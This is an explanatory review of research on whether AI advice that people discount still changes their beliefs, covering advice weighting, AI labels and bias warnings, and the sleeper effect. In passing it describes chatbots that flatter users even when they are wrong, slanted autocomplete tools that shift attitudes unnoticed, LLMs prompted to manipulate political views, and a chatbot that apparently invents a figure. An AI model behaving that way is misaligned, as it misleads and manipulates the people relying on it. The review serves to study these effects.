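# Delayed and Cumulative Effects on Belief of AI Advice That People Consciously Discount

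## What it means to be influenced by advice one rejects

People discount advice when they consciously give it less weight because they doubt its source or accuracy. Chatbots, search summaries and writing assistants now supply a good deal of the advice people read, and readers often discount it. Psychologists have long asked whether discounted propaganda and advertising can still change what someone believes weeks or months later, and researchers now ask the same about AI advice. The effect of a single piece of advice may fade, last or increase, and small changes from repeated exposure could add up over many conversations.

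Suppose a town is debating a lower speed limit, and a resident asks a chatbot how many road injuries a year the limit would prevent. Her own guess is 100, and the chatbot answers 200 without giving a source. She suspects that it made the figure up, moves her guess to 110 and thinks no more about it. Six weeks later a neighbour asks her the same question and she says 130, which is closer to the advice she rejected. These facts do not establish that the chatbot's answer caused the later change.

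### Influence is a comparison

Influence here means the difference between what a person believes after a message and what she would have believed without it. Graham and Coppock (2021), in *Asking About Attitude Change*, write this in the notation of potential outcomes: Y(1) is the attitude a person would express knowing some piece of information, Y(0) is the attitude she would express without it, and the effect of the information on her is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both attitudes. In the resident's case, we don't know what number she would have given at six weeks if she had never asked the chatbot. She might have reached 125 on her own, perhaps because the local paper ran a series on road accidents. Researchers therefore show a message to a random half of their participants and compare the two groups, which gives the average influence on the group but not the influence on any one person.

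Asking people whether information changed their views can give misleading answers. Graham and Coppock tested this with Tony Cornish, a Republican state legislator in Minnesota whom a Democratic colleague had accused of sexual harassment. Some respondents read about the accusation and said whether it made them more or less likely to support him. Among Democrats, 87% said less likely, while 57% of Republicans said it made no difference. Other respondents read a description of Cornish with or without the accusation and rated their support on a seven-point scale. The accusation lowered support by about two points among Republicans but had no detectable effect among Democrats, who hardly supported him even without it. The Democrats had apparently answered the question about change by giving their opinion of him. According to the *Errata on Graham and Coppock (2021)*, self-reports pointed in the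 opposite direction from the experimental result in 12 of 20 such comparisons. Asking people to imagine what they would have thought without the information worked much better, with the wrong direction in 3 of 20, but their answers are still guesses.

After a delay, people can also be wrong about what they used to believe. Graham and Coppock cite long-term studies in which people remembered their past attitudes as closer to their present ones than they had been. The resident could sincerely but wrongly say that she had always thought it was about 130.

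There is similar evidence for AI. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, had 278 people rate products after reading a description, then again after an AI summary of customer reviews and after the reviews themselves, in random order. The AI summary moved people's ratings more than the reviews did in about 27–28% of cases, yet participants ranked it as more helpful than the reviews in only 15.6%. They underrated the AI's influence about five times as often as they overrated it. They had some awareness of its effect, since the sources they ranked higher tended to have moved them more, but the correlation was modest. This is the closest experiment to the resident's case, but ranking a summary below real reviews is a milder judgment than rejecting it, and all the measurements came from a single sitting. The analysis was also not planned in advance.

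AI can also influence people whether or not they notice it. In the two experiments of *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, with 2,582 participants, people's stated attitudes moved towards the position of a slanted autocomplete tool, and most did not notice the slant or its effect. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026), a study of personalised AI arguments, participants reported feeling influenced, but their rankings still moved.

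### Weight of advice

Research on advice taking has its own standard measure. A participant makes a numerical estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a revised one. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the participant covers:

weight of advice = (revised estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

For the resident on the first day, this is (110 − 100) / (200 − 100), or 0.1. A score of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, 0.5 that she moved her estimate halfway toward it, and 1 that she adopted it.

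*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 participants and found that people gave advice a mean weight of 0.39, where 0 means keeping their initial estimate and 1 means adopting the adviser's. The mean was 0.48 for advisers whose descriptions suggested high-quality advice and 0.37 for those described neutrally. For advisers presented as poor, for instance as novices, it was still 0.32, or 0.29 after a correction for studies that may have gone unpublished. So distrust lowers the weight people give to advice but, on average, leaves it well above zero, though the datasets were not specific to AI advice.

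The formula becomes unstable when the advice is close to the first estimate, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out. If the chatbot had said 101 and the resident had moved to 103, her score would be 3. The score turns negative when people move away from the advice, and Bailey and colleagues note that researchers usually reset negative scores to zero, which raises the average. This could matter a good deal for AI. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) recorded the beliefs of 304 people before and after an AI response and found that 19.3% of answers moved against the AI's position. Some of those participants had misread which side the AI was on, and the figure falls to 12.2% when based on what they thought it had said. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* addresses another problem, which is that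 an average can hide very different behaviour. A group mean of 0.1 might come from ten people who each moved a tenth of the way, or from one who adopted the advice and nine who ignored it.

Weight of advice differs from influence because it uses a person's first estimate as a stand-in for what they would have believed without the advice. That is reasonable over two minutes but not over six weeks, because people's views change for many reasons. Weight of advice and influence can differ even on the same day. In a pension experiment, *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026), investors moved on average 0.41 of the distance to the portfolio an AI recommended, while the gap between groups who received different recommendations was 0.368 of the gap between the recommendations.

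### Why a low score on the day leaves the matter open

The resident's 0.1 reflects how she treated the chatbot's figure while her reason for doubting it was fresh. Rejecting the figure did not erase it from her memory, and when she has to answer from memory six weeks later, she may recall "200" more readily than why she dismissed it. Psychologists call a later rise in the influence of a discounted message the sleeper effect. If she has seen the figure again in the meantime, the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate repeated statements as truer, could also push her toward it.

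The effect could just as well shrink. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study in which human or AI advisers counselled people on military dilemmas, many participants who at first followed the advice later moved back towards their original position, especially those with a human adviser, so their early answers overstated the lasting effect. For most AI advice, nobody knows whether the effect grows or shrinks, because nearly all experiments measure opinions straight after exposure and few contact people again, as Noels, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) found in their survey of the field, *Persuasion with Large Language Models*.

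Studies that record only a yes or no also miss drops in confidence. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, 21.0% of responses switched to the AI's side, and another 9.0% stayed on the opposite side with less confidence. A count of final answers would group that 9.0% with the responses that did not change at all. Someone whose confidence has dropped from 90% to 60% would plausibly need less persuasion to switch later, though the experiment did not include a later attempt to persuade them.

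### Three kinds of discounting

The resident could have had different reasons for her doubt. She might distrust AI in general, like the participant in the study by Wang and colleagues who wrote, "I listen to people over AI." She might distrust this system's motives because she believes the company behind it has a stake in the speed limit. Or she might think this particular answer is wrong because she knows that the town had only 120 road injuries last year, so no speed limit could prevent 200.

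These doubts should weaken at different rates. If she knows about the 120 injuries, that fact contradicts the chatbot's figure whenever she thinks about it, even if she has forgotten where the figure came from. General distrust of AI counters the figure only if she remembers that it came from a chatbot, and it gives her no better number. Suspicion about motives also depends on remembering the source, but it at least suggests whether the figure is too high or too low. A specific objection should therefore last longest, but this is a prediction from how the doubts work, and none of the AI experiments described so far tracked them separately over time.

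A low weight of advice may not reflect any of these doubts. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* attributes it to people's confidence in their own first judgment as well as to low trust in the advice. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* lists other explanations, including that people stay anchored to their first number and that they know their own reasons but not the adviser's. That literature calls all such underweighting "advice discounting", but this report uses "discounting" only for conscious doubt. An experiment on discounted advice therefore has to ask people why they held back as well as measure how far they moved toward the advice.

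### Decay, persistence, growth and accumulation

Suppose researchers could measure the chatbot's influence on the resident on the first day and again at six weeks. On the first day it is 10, because she said 110 and would otherwise have stayed at 100. At six weeks, the influence has decayed if it is below 10, persisted if it is still 10, and grown if it is above 10. Her answer at six weeks is 130 in all three cases, which differ only in the answer she would have given without the chatbot.

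| Her answer at six weeks without the chatbot | Influence at six weeks | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 125 | 5 | Decay |
| 120 | 10 | Persistence |
| 100 | 30 | Growth |

In the top row, her view has moved towards the advice while the influence of the advice has halved. In a study that followed only people who had talked to the chatbot, this would look like growing influence.

Accumulation is influence that builds up over repeated exposures, whether the effect of each one fades, lasts or grows. Suppose a person asks an AI about the speed limit every six weeks, each answer adds 10 to her estimate, and half of the existing influence fades before the next conversation. Measured just after each conversation, the total influence is 10, then 15, then 17.5, and it levels off towards 20, even though the effect of each answer fades. A single answer can also gain influence over time while hearing it again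 adds nothing. An experiment with one conversation and a follow-up therefore cannot detect accumulation, however long the follow-up. An experiment with twenty conversations and one final measurement cannot distinguish a gradual build-up from the lasting effect of one memorable conversation.

### When is delayed influence a mistake?

Some cases are hard to classify under these definitions. The chatbot might also have explained that the limit would help because slower cars need less distance to stop. The resident can check that reasoning without trusting the chatbot. If she accepts it, the chatbot has influenced her, and she has responded as people should to a good argument from a dubious source. Yet researchers who measured only her trust in the AI would record her as having rejected its advice and changed her mind anyway. *Annie, Are You Okay?* describes a less comfortable case, in which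 people doubted parts of an AI's argument but its overall presentation still swayed them, particularly if they knew little about the topic.

Or she looks up the council's own study in the third week, finds a figure of 190 and revises her estimate sharply upwards. If the chatbot's answer prompted her to look, the whole revision counts as its influence, which has therefore grown. If she would have read the study anyway, none of the revision counts. In both cases she bases her belief on the council's evidence and has made no error.

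The case is harder when she remembers the number but forgets that it came from a chatbot. This still counts as influence, because the definition doesn't require her to know where a belief came from. She would object to her new estimate if she recalled its origin, but it isn't necessarily a mistake. Her 130 is more accurate than the 110 she gave when she was on her guard if the true figure is 180, and less accurate if it is 90.

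Much therefore depends on whether the distrust was warranted, and often it is not. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, participants favoured their own judgments over an adviser's even when no difference in accuracy justified it, and missed an average of 13% of the possible gains in accuracy. The model in *Beyond AI advice* (2026) implies that accepting more of an AI's advice improves decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person, and can harm them when the person is more accurate. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) counts rejecting good advice as a failure, along with accepting bad advice. By that standard, the resident's 0.1 may have been the error, and her later drift may have partly corrected it.

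Someone who discounts sound advice and then forgets where it came from may drift towards the truth, but only by luck. Forgetting the source removes doubt about invented figures as readily as about sound ones, so this person has no protection the next time. The process does more harm overall when people's doubts closely track the quality of the advice, because they lose a better judgment as those doubts fade. An experiment that finds growing influence from discounted advice shows that the advice had an effect, but whether that effect is harmful also depends on whether the advice was right.

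## Whether labels and warnings reduce AI's influence at first

Researchers who want to know whether AI's influence rebounds first have to find out whether distrust lowered it. The chatbot's figure was 100 above the resident's own guess, and she moved her estimate by 10. If people who trusted the same answer moved theirs by 50 on average, her distrust reduced the shift by about 40, and some of that could return if she later forgot why she had doubted the figure. If people who trusted it also moved by only 10, her distrust did not reduce the shift, and fading doubts could not explain a later rise in the chatbot's influence.

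Researchers can test whether discounting reduces AI's influence by giving a random half of their participants a reason to discount the text (a "discounting cue"), such as an "AI-generated" label or a bias warning. This is a stronger test than comparing trusting people with suspicious ones, because those two groups differ in many other ways. Labels that only identify the author as an AI usually have little effect on how persuasive a text is. Some warnings about an AI's motives or political bias have cut its influence by a quarter to a half, while others have had no detectable effect.

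### Labels that name the author

Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. They told one group that an expert AI model had written the message, told another that a policy expert had, and told the third nothing about the author. All three groups read the same text on each policy. The messages moved people's views by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI label made no detectable difference. Of those who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, compared with 92.0% across both labelled groups, so few people had missed or doubted the AI label.

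This null result is fairly precise. The difference between the AI label and no label was 0.11 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96, so the label probably removed less than a fifth of the message's effect. A larger reduction is possible when the AI label is compared with the human label. People moved 1.04 points less when they thought an AI had written the message, and the interval extends to 2.89 points less. Older participants responded worse to the AI label than to the human one, so some people may have discounted the message without this showing in the average.

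Most participants, however, seem not to have discounted the message at all. They judged it about as accurate with the AI label as without it, and the word "expert" may have made it seem more credible. People can believe that an AI wrote something without thinking less of it. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a neutral or flattering label doesn't trigger discounting, but weak evidence about advice that people have consciously discounted.

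Wider evidence on authorship mostly agrees. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* cites Huang and Wang's meta-analysis of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants, in which AI and human communicators had similar effects on attitudes, though AI had less effect on what people intended to do. However, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes an experiment with 554 people in which conversations with a language model reduced belief in COVID-19 conspiracy theories more when participants thought they were talking to a human. The review also describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label made corrections of health misinformation less persuasive, although strong arguments partly made up for this.

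Labels have a clearer effect on images. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, ran two experiments in which 7,579 Americans each saw a social media post with a misleading AI-generated image. After an unrelated task, participants rated how much they believed the post's claims. Labels lowered belief by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. The wording made some difference. In the first experiment, a plain "AI-generated" label lowered belief by 0.14, while a label describing the image as manipulated lowered it by 0.27. In the second, a label saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34.

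One likely reason is that people treat a photograph as evidence because they assume a camera recorded the scene. Learning that an AI made the picture removes that evidence, whereas an argument for paying student athletes is as good or bad whoever wrote it. The chatbot's figure of 200 falls between these two cases. The resident can't check an unsourced number by reasoning, so its origin should matter more to her than an argument's would.

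A label can also push people in the wrong direction. In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang (2026) asked 433 people in China to rate the credibility of eight AI-written posts about food safety and disease prevention, four true and four false. Some posts, chosen at random for each participant, carried a red label saying that AI had generated the content. Lin and Zhang estimated from a fitted model that the label lowered the credibility of true posts by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale and raised that of false posts by about 0.7. This nearly eliminated the gap between true and false posts, which was about 0.8 points without the label. Among participants with more negative attitudes to AI, the label lowered the credibility of true posts further but still raised that of false posts about food, though by less.

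Lin and Zhang suggest that people see machines as objective, which would make false claims that sound factual more believable, but also as cold and therefore poor at explaining things. Their result comes from only eight posts and departs from most earlier findings. For instance, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) found in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* that labels lowered perceived accuracy, with limited effects beyond that. Still, researchers can't assume that an AI label makes people discount what they read, because it may make some readers trust some claims more.

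### Warnings about motives and bias

A warning that an AI may be trying to manipulate people gives them a stronger reason to discount its advice than a label that only identifies it as an AI. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested such a warning in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants discussed a political topic with a language model instructed to change their view, usually by arguing against the position they had just given. Before the discussion, some read a short paragraph explaining that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present information selectively.

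This general warning cut the change in attitudes and beliefs by 45.9% (confidence interval 33.4% to 58.4%). In the second experiment, another group read the same paragraph and also learned which side the AI would take. The extra information had no detectable effect, so people could resist the persuasion without knowing its direction.

The estimate that warnings cut the AI's influence by about half is rough. Unwarned participants moved by an average of 8.42 points on a 100-point scale, but the interval runs from 0.50 to 16.34. When Orchinik and Rand pooled the results in points instead of percentages, the warnings removed 2.06 points, about a quarter of that average, probably because the two calculations weight the topics differently. Some of the movement may also not have been persuasion, because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time. Both groups would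 drift in this way, so the comparison between warned and unwarned people remains sound.

DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, tested warnings that accused ChatGPT of party bias. Each of their 2,144 American participants held an economic misconception, such as that rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing. ChatGPT tried to persuade them of the consensus view among economists in three rounds of conversation. Before the conversation, one group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. Another group read a similar warning that also described the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with a leading politician from that party.

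The shorter warning cut belief change by 23% and the longer one by 28%. Among people who had strongly held a misconception, 34.4% of those who read no warning completely reversed their view, compared with 22.1% of those who read the longer warning. Another group read an even-handed notice that AI systems may be biased despite their designers' efforts. Both partisan warnings protected people significantly more than this notice did.

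Here, naming the direction of the bias seems to matter, whereas Orchinik and Rand found that it added nothing. What the general messages implied could explain the difference. The even-handed notice presented bias as a fault that developers were trying to fix, while Orchinik and Rand's paragraph raised the possibility of deliberate manipulation. People may respond mainly to the suggestion that someone is using the AI against them. Neither experiment compared warnings that differed only in this respect, so this explanation is a guess.

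To see how people resisted, DiGiuseppe and Robison also had a language model compare pairs of transcripts and judge which participant was more argumentative and which more dismissive. People who read the longer warning wrote more and argued more, but showed little sign of being more dismissive. If warned people resist mainly by arguing, their resistance may be fairly durable, because a specific objection should outlast distrust of the source. However, the study measured beliefs only right after the conversation.

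### When warnings leave influence largely intact

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, asked people who believed a conspiracy theory to discuss it with an AI that argued against it. In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 10.9 points out of 100 after the standard conversation. It fell by 9.1 points among participants who learned beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds, and by 11.9 among those who read that the conversation was a debate. Neither result differed detectably from the standard one. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning, and belief then fell by 3.8 points. Evidence against the theory apparently persuaded people even when they knew why the AI was presenting it.

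Each group with a different introduction had about 130 people, so these comparisons could reliably detect only large effects. The researchers calculated that they had an 80% chance of detecting a 53–63% cut in the AI's effect, which is larger than either Orchinik and Rand or DiGiuseppe and Robison found. Their best estimate is that disclosing the AI's aim reduced its effect by 1.8 points, but the interval extends to a reduction of 6.1 points. A 28% cut would have been about 3 points and a 46% cut about 5, so the result is compatible with both. For the debate framing, the interval extends only to a reduction of 3.6 points, which is compatible with a 28% cut but makes a 46% cut unlikely.

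The warnings also differed in content. Telling people that an AI will try to change their minds doesn't imply that its facts are wrong or selective, and openness about its aim might even make them trust it more. Orchinik and Rand suggest that the difference may instead be between factual beliefs and political issues with reasonable arguments on both sides, with warnings affecting the two differently. But the partisan warnings also weakened persuasion in the experiment on economic misconceptions, which makes a strict division of this kind doubtful.

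Warnings failed more clearly in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, which tested slanted autocomplete tools. In its second experiment, people wrote about the death penalty, fracking, genetically modified organisms or voting rights for felons. The researchers told some of them about the AI's bias before they wrote and others afterwards. Neither warning reduced the shift in attitudes, according to Cornell University's announcement of the results, *AI assistants can sway writers’ attitudes, even when they’re watching for bias* (2026). Sterling Williams-Ceci, the lead author, had expected both to help, as they have in research on misinformation.

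Warnings might be less useful for autocomplete than for a chatbot's answer, which a reader can stop and object to. Autocomplete suggestions appear while a writer is still working out what to say, so she may come to regard the resulting thoughts as her own. In the first experiment, participants who saw pro-testing suggestions while writing about standardised tests shifted more than those who read a list of AI-generated arguments for testing, which implies that the format had an effect beyond that of the arguments. Copying the text can't be the whole explanation, because Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write* reports that attitudes shifted even among people who used none of the suggestions. Neither account gives effect sizes, so the warnings could still have had a modest benefit.

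The timing of warnings doesn't explain why these experiments disagree. Orchinik and Rand, DiGiuseppe and Robison, and Costello and colleagues all warned participants before the conversation, yet obtained different results. Timing could still matter in principle, since someone who learns of a bias only afterwards can't argue back as she reads. The autocomplete experiment compared warnings given before and after, but neither helped, so its results give no reason to prefer one.

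Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that warnings helped partially, and also tested what happened once the AI was gone. In their first experiment, 175 students classified images of invented tissue samples by whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI recommended an answer for each of 60 images and was systematically wrong about one type of sample, which appeared ten times. Students told nothing about the AI's accuracy misclassified 29% of those samples, those told it was right 80% of the time misclassified 20%, and those told it was wrong 20% of the time misclassified 13%. The difference between the first and last groups was significant only in the second half of these trials. The warnings did not make students reject the AI's correct recommendations.

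The students then classified 25 more images without help. Their error rates on the same type of sample were 19%, 13% and 7%, in the same order as before, but the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant. In the second experiment, a general warning about AI errors and biases reduced the tendency to copy the AI's mistake. In the third, warned participants who worked with the AI still made more errors than people who worked without it. So the warning reduced the AI's influence but did not remove it, even though the correct answer was visible on the screen. The resident could not check the chatbot's estimate of road injuries in this way.

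### Lower trust and lower influence

A warning can change how people rate an AI more than it changes how they respond to it. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk about a real personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot, which was instructed to treat whatever the user had done as reasonable and justified. Some participants saw a banner above the conversation identifying the chatbot as AI. For others, the banner also said that the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The strongest version also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

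The basic banner had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. The two stronger banners lowered trust in the chatbot by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, depending on the kind of trust, and its perceived objectivity by 0.11. But people who saw them remained about as sure they had been in the right and were no more willing to apologise or make amends. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery works partly by making people feel understood, which the banners did not reduce. People may also accept that a chatbot flatters its users in general but doubt that it is flattering them.

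The contrast between perception and influence is weaker than the paper's title implies. With the stronger banners, people's confidence that they had been in the right fell by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations. These falls were not statistically significant, but they were only slightly smaller than the significant fall of 0.11 in perceived objectivity. Their confidence intervals include falls as large as 0.19 and 0.20, and the researchers had set 0.15 in advance as the smallest effect of interest, so the banners could have offered modest protection on this measure. The evidence of no benefit is stronger for people's willingness to repair the relationship, at least with the strongest banner, where the upper end of the interval is an improvement of 0.09.

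Orchinik and Rand found the reverse pattern. Their warnings reduced persuasion but did not significantly reduce trust in generative AI, which fell by 0.83 points out of 100. The trust question was about the technology in general, and a person can be wary of one chatbot on one political topic and still trust AI to help with other things. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ratings and influence fell together. The longer warning lowered general trust in AI chatbots by 0.10 standard deviations and the rated persuasiveness of the conversation by 0.31, while people's agreement with their misconception was 0.22 higher than it would have been without the warning.

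AI also retains much of its influence over people who distrust it in general. Costello and colleagues combined three experiments with 2,594 people who had rated their trust in AI on a seven-point scale before discussing a conspiracy theory with it. Belief fell about 2.1 points more for each additional point of trust. But even people whose trust was one standard deviation below average reduced their belief by 10.7 points more than similarly distrustful people in the control group. The experiments did not randomly assign trust, so other differences between trusting and distrustful people could explain some of the pattern. Participants may also have distrusted AI in general without discounting the particular evidence they read.

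Ratings of trust are therefore a poor guide to how much distrust has reduced AI's influence. A researcher who chose a warning because it lowered trust might find no rebound weeks later simply because the warning had never reduced influence. Even the more effective warnings leave fairly little influence to recover. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, warnings reduced influence by about 2 points out of 100 when averaged in points, or by about 4 if we apply the 46% reduction to the average change among unwarned people. Forgetting the warning completely should not, by itself, add more than that, and the effect of the conversation itself might shrink in the meantime.

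## The sleeper effect: definition and evidence

The sleeper effect is a delayed rise in the influence of a discounted message. Psychologists have looked for it since the 1940s, using films, articles and advertisements from sources that participants had reason to distrust. They have applied the name to two different results, and a third result resembles both. Only one of the three involves a rejected message persuading people after a delay.

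### Three patterns that look alike

Suppose researchers in the resident's town ask people to rate their support for the lower speed limit from 0 to 100. They give some people an argument for the limit from a source those people distrust and give others nothing to read. They question everyone on the same day and again six weeks later. In an absolute sleeper effect, the distrusted argument gains influence:

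| Absolute sleeper effect | Same day | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusted source | 52 | 60 |
| No message | 50 | 50 |
| Influence of the distrusted source | 2 | 10 |

People who read nothing did not change their views, so the argument accounts for the whole rise of 8 points.

In a relative sleeper effect, the gap between a trusted and a distrusted source narrows, but the distrusted source gains nothing. Detecting this takes another group, who read the same argument from a source they trust:

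| Relative sleeper effect | Same day | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted source | 70 | 66 |
| Distrusted source | 52 | 60 |
| No message | 50 | 58 |
| Influence of the trusted source | 20 | 8 |
| Influence of the distrusted source | 2 | 2 |

Support again rises by 8 points among people who read the distrusted argument, but it rises just as much among people who read nothing, perhaps because of a bad accident in the town. The gap between the two sources shrinks from 18 points to 6 only because the trusted one has lost influence. The gap can also shrink when opinion in the town is stable, if the trusted source loses influence faster than the distrusted one.

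In a fading boomerang, the message backfires at first and opinion then returns to normal:

| Fading boomerang | Same day | Six weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Distrusted source | 42 | 50 |
| No message | 50 | 50 |
| Influence of the distrusted source | −8 | 0 |

Here the argument annoyed its readers, who got over it. At six weeks they think what they would have thought anyway.

The distrusted group's ratings rise by 8 points in all three tables, so researchers who followed only that group could not tell the patterns apart. Adding a trusted source would not be enough, because the gap between the sources can narrow in every case. Researchers need to compare the distrusted group with people who saw no message, at both times. Kumkale and Albarracín (2004), in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*, count a sleeper effect as absolute only if the people who discounted the message start at least as favourable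 to it as the no-message group and then become more favourable by a significantly larger amount than that group does.

Even that test can miss a boomerang effect in some readers, because it compares group averages. Suppose the distrusted argument moves four-fifths of its readers 5 points towards the speed limit and the rest 10 points away. On average, the group starts 2 points above the people who read nothing, so the message does not seem to have backfired. If the annoyed readers then return to their original views and nobody else changes, the difference doubles to 4 points, although the argument has persuaded nobody new. This could easily happen with AI advice, since some participants in the experiment by Wu and colleagues moved away from the AI's position.

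### The early experiments

The idea comes from research on US Army propaganda films during the Second World War. In work published in 1949, Carl Hovland, Arthur Lumsdaine and Fred Sheffield compared soldiers who had watched a film about the Battle of Britain with soldiers who had not, questioning them either 5 days or 9 weeks after the showing. *Sleeper Effect In Psychology* reports that viewers showed little extra sympathy for the British at 5 days but more at 9 weeks. This growing difference between viewers and non-viewers is the pattern of an absolute sleeper effect.

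Hovland's team suspected that the soldiers had first dismissed the film as propaganda, then later remembered its claims but forgot why they had doubted them. The team could not test this because every viewer saw the same film from the same source. Soldiers who thought the film was propaganda changed their opinions less, but such people may be harder to persuade in general.

Gillig and Greenwald (1974), in *Is It Time to Lay the Sleeper Effect to Rest?*, pointed out that the effect appeared on only some of the opinion questions the soldiers answered, and that Hovland's team had no stated rule for predicting which ones. On a long enough questionnaire, a few answers will shift in the direction of a sleeper effect by chance.

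Hovland and Weiss (1951), in *The Influence of Source Credibility on Communication Effectiveness*, varied the sources named for the same articles. They gave Yale students a booklet with four short articles, on antihistamines, atomic submarines, a steel shortage and the future of cinemas. Each article ended with the name of a source that most students trusted or one that most did not. For example, an article saying that atomic submarines were feasible might be attributed to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whom 94% of students rated trustworthy, or to the Soviet newspaper Pravda, which 1% did. The students gave their opinions five days before reading, immediately afterwards and four weeks later. Only 61 students attended all three sessions, which left 244 readings to analyse, four per student.

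Immediately after the students read the articles, a net 23.0% of their opinions had moved towards the position of a trusted source and 6.6% towards that of a distrusted one, after subtracting those that moved away. Four weeks later, the figures were about 12% and 14%. Distrust had reduced the articles' influence by more than two-thirds at first, but it made no visible difference after four weeks.

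They also learned about as much from distrusted sources as from trusted ones. They answered 3.3 of 4 factual questions correctly on articles from distrusted sources and 3.4 on articles from trusted ones, and the scores were still about equal after four weeks. If AI advice works the same way, the resident would remember the chatbot's figure about as well as someone who had believed it.

The experiment had no control group that read nothing. Having versions of each article for and against partly made up for this, because a general shift of opinion would have moved some students towards their article's position and others away from it. More seriously, Hovland and Weiss tested whether the two sources changed differently, but did not separately establish that the rise for distrusted sources was more than chance. Their significant result is therefore evidence of a relative sleeper effect. The distrusted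 articles may have gained influence, but the gap narrowed mostly because the trusted articles lost about 11 percentage points, while the distrusted ones gained about 7.

### Seven attempts to repeat it

By the early 1970s, about three-quarters of the recent social psychology textbooks on Gillig and Greenwald's shelves presented the sleeper effect as established. The researchers wanted to use it as the starting point for another study, but they could not produce it in seven tests with 656 people.

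Participants watched a videotaped talk that opposed the widespread use of penicillin or routine medical check-ups, or recommended massive daily doses of vitamin C. In some tests, the speaker was a "nature therapist" hostile to modern medicine. In others, participants learned that the content was not necessarily factual. They gave their opinions soon after the talk and again 10 to 14 days later.

The first three tests also included a trusted source, and participants who had no counterarguments to hand showed the usual pattern. Over time, their agreement with the trusted source fell significantly, their agreement with the distrusted source rose by a small amount that could easily have been chance, and the gap narrowed. Among participants who had read a point-by-point rebuttal just before the talk, neither source's influence changed much, although the difference between the two groups of participants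 was only borderline significant.

Across all seven tests, the opinions of people who heard the distrusted source stayed about the same. Gillig and Greenwald calculated that they had a 95% chance of detecting a rise of half a point on their 15-point scale. They based this on the 273 people who heard a distrusted source and gave their opinions both times. Half a point is roughly 0.2 standard deviations of the changes they recorded, so the tests rule out a moderate average rise under these conditions but not a very small one.

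The vitamin C talk also produced a real example of a fading boomerang. People who watched it at first agreed with it less than people who had not seen it. Their agreement rose over the following days but stayed below that group's. Without a no-message group, this rise would have looked like a sleeper effect. When Gillig and Greenwald excluded the vitamin C test, agreement with the distrusted talks fell slightly over time.

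They concluded that the fading influence of trusted sources could alone explain the earlier findings, and wrote that if the effect was alive, "we do not know where it is living". Capon and Hulbert (1973) had also been sceptical after reviewing the literature in *The Sleeper Effect*. They found the effect only under restrictive conditions and in subgroups that researchers had defined by personality. But in 1978, Charles Gruder and colleagues obtained absolute effects under conditions they had chosen to favour such effects.

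### The evidence combined

Kumkale and Albarracín collected 72 data sets from 24 reports dated between 1951 and 2003. For each group, they divided the change in agreement between the first and the delayed measurement by the standard deviation of the scores to get a standardised effect size, d. A positive d means that people came to agree more with the message.

| Group | Change over time (d) | 95% confidence interval | Data sets |
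|---|---|---|---|
| Message with a reason to accept it, such as a trusted source | −0.21 | −0.27 to −0.15 | 47 |
| Message with no information about its credibility | −0.11 | −0.21 to −0.02 | 17 |
| Message with a discounting cue | +0.08 | 0.03 to 0.13 | 72 |
| No message | +0.08 | −0.02 to 0.20 | 13 |

If ratings on a 100-point scale had a standard deviation of 25, they would rise over time by 2 points among people given a discounting cue and fall by about 5 points among people given a reason to accept the message.

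On average, people who discounted a message moved towards it over time by the same amount as people who had never seen it. Only the first rise is statistically significant, because the second estimate comes from just 13 data sets with 425 people, compared with 72 data sets with 2,480 people for the first. Kumkale and Albarracín accordingly describe the overall result as a relative sleeper effect rather than an absolute one.

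Another comparison in the same review gives more support to the idea that the message's influence grew over time. People who had received a discounting cue agreed with the message more than people who had seen no message, by 0.19 at the first measurement and 0.30 at the delayed one. This apparent rise is weak evidence of growth, because the first figure comes from 26 data sets and the second from 22, the confidence intervals overlap (0.10 to 0.28 and 0.20 to 0.40), and Kumkale and Albarracín did not test the difference.

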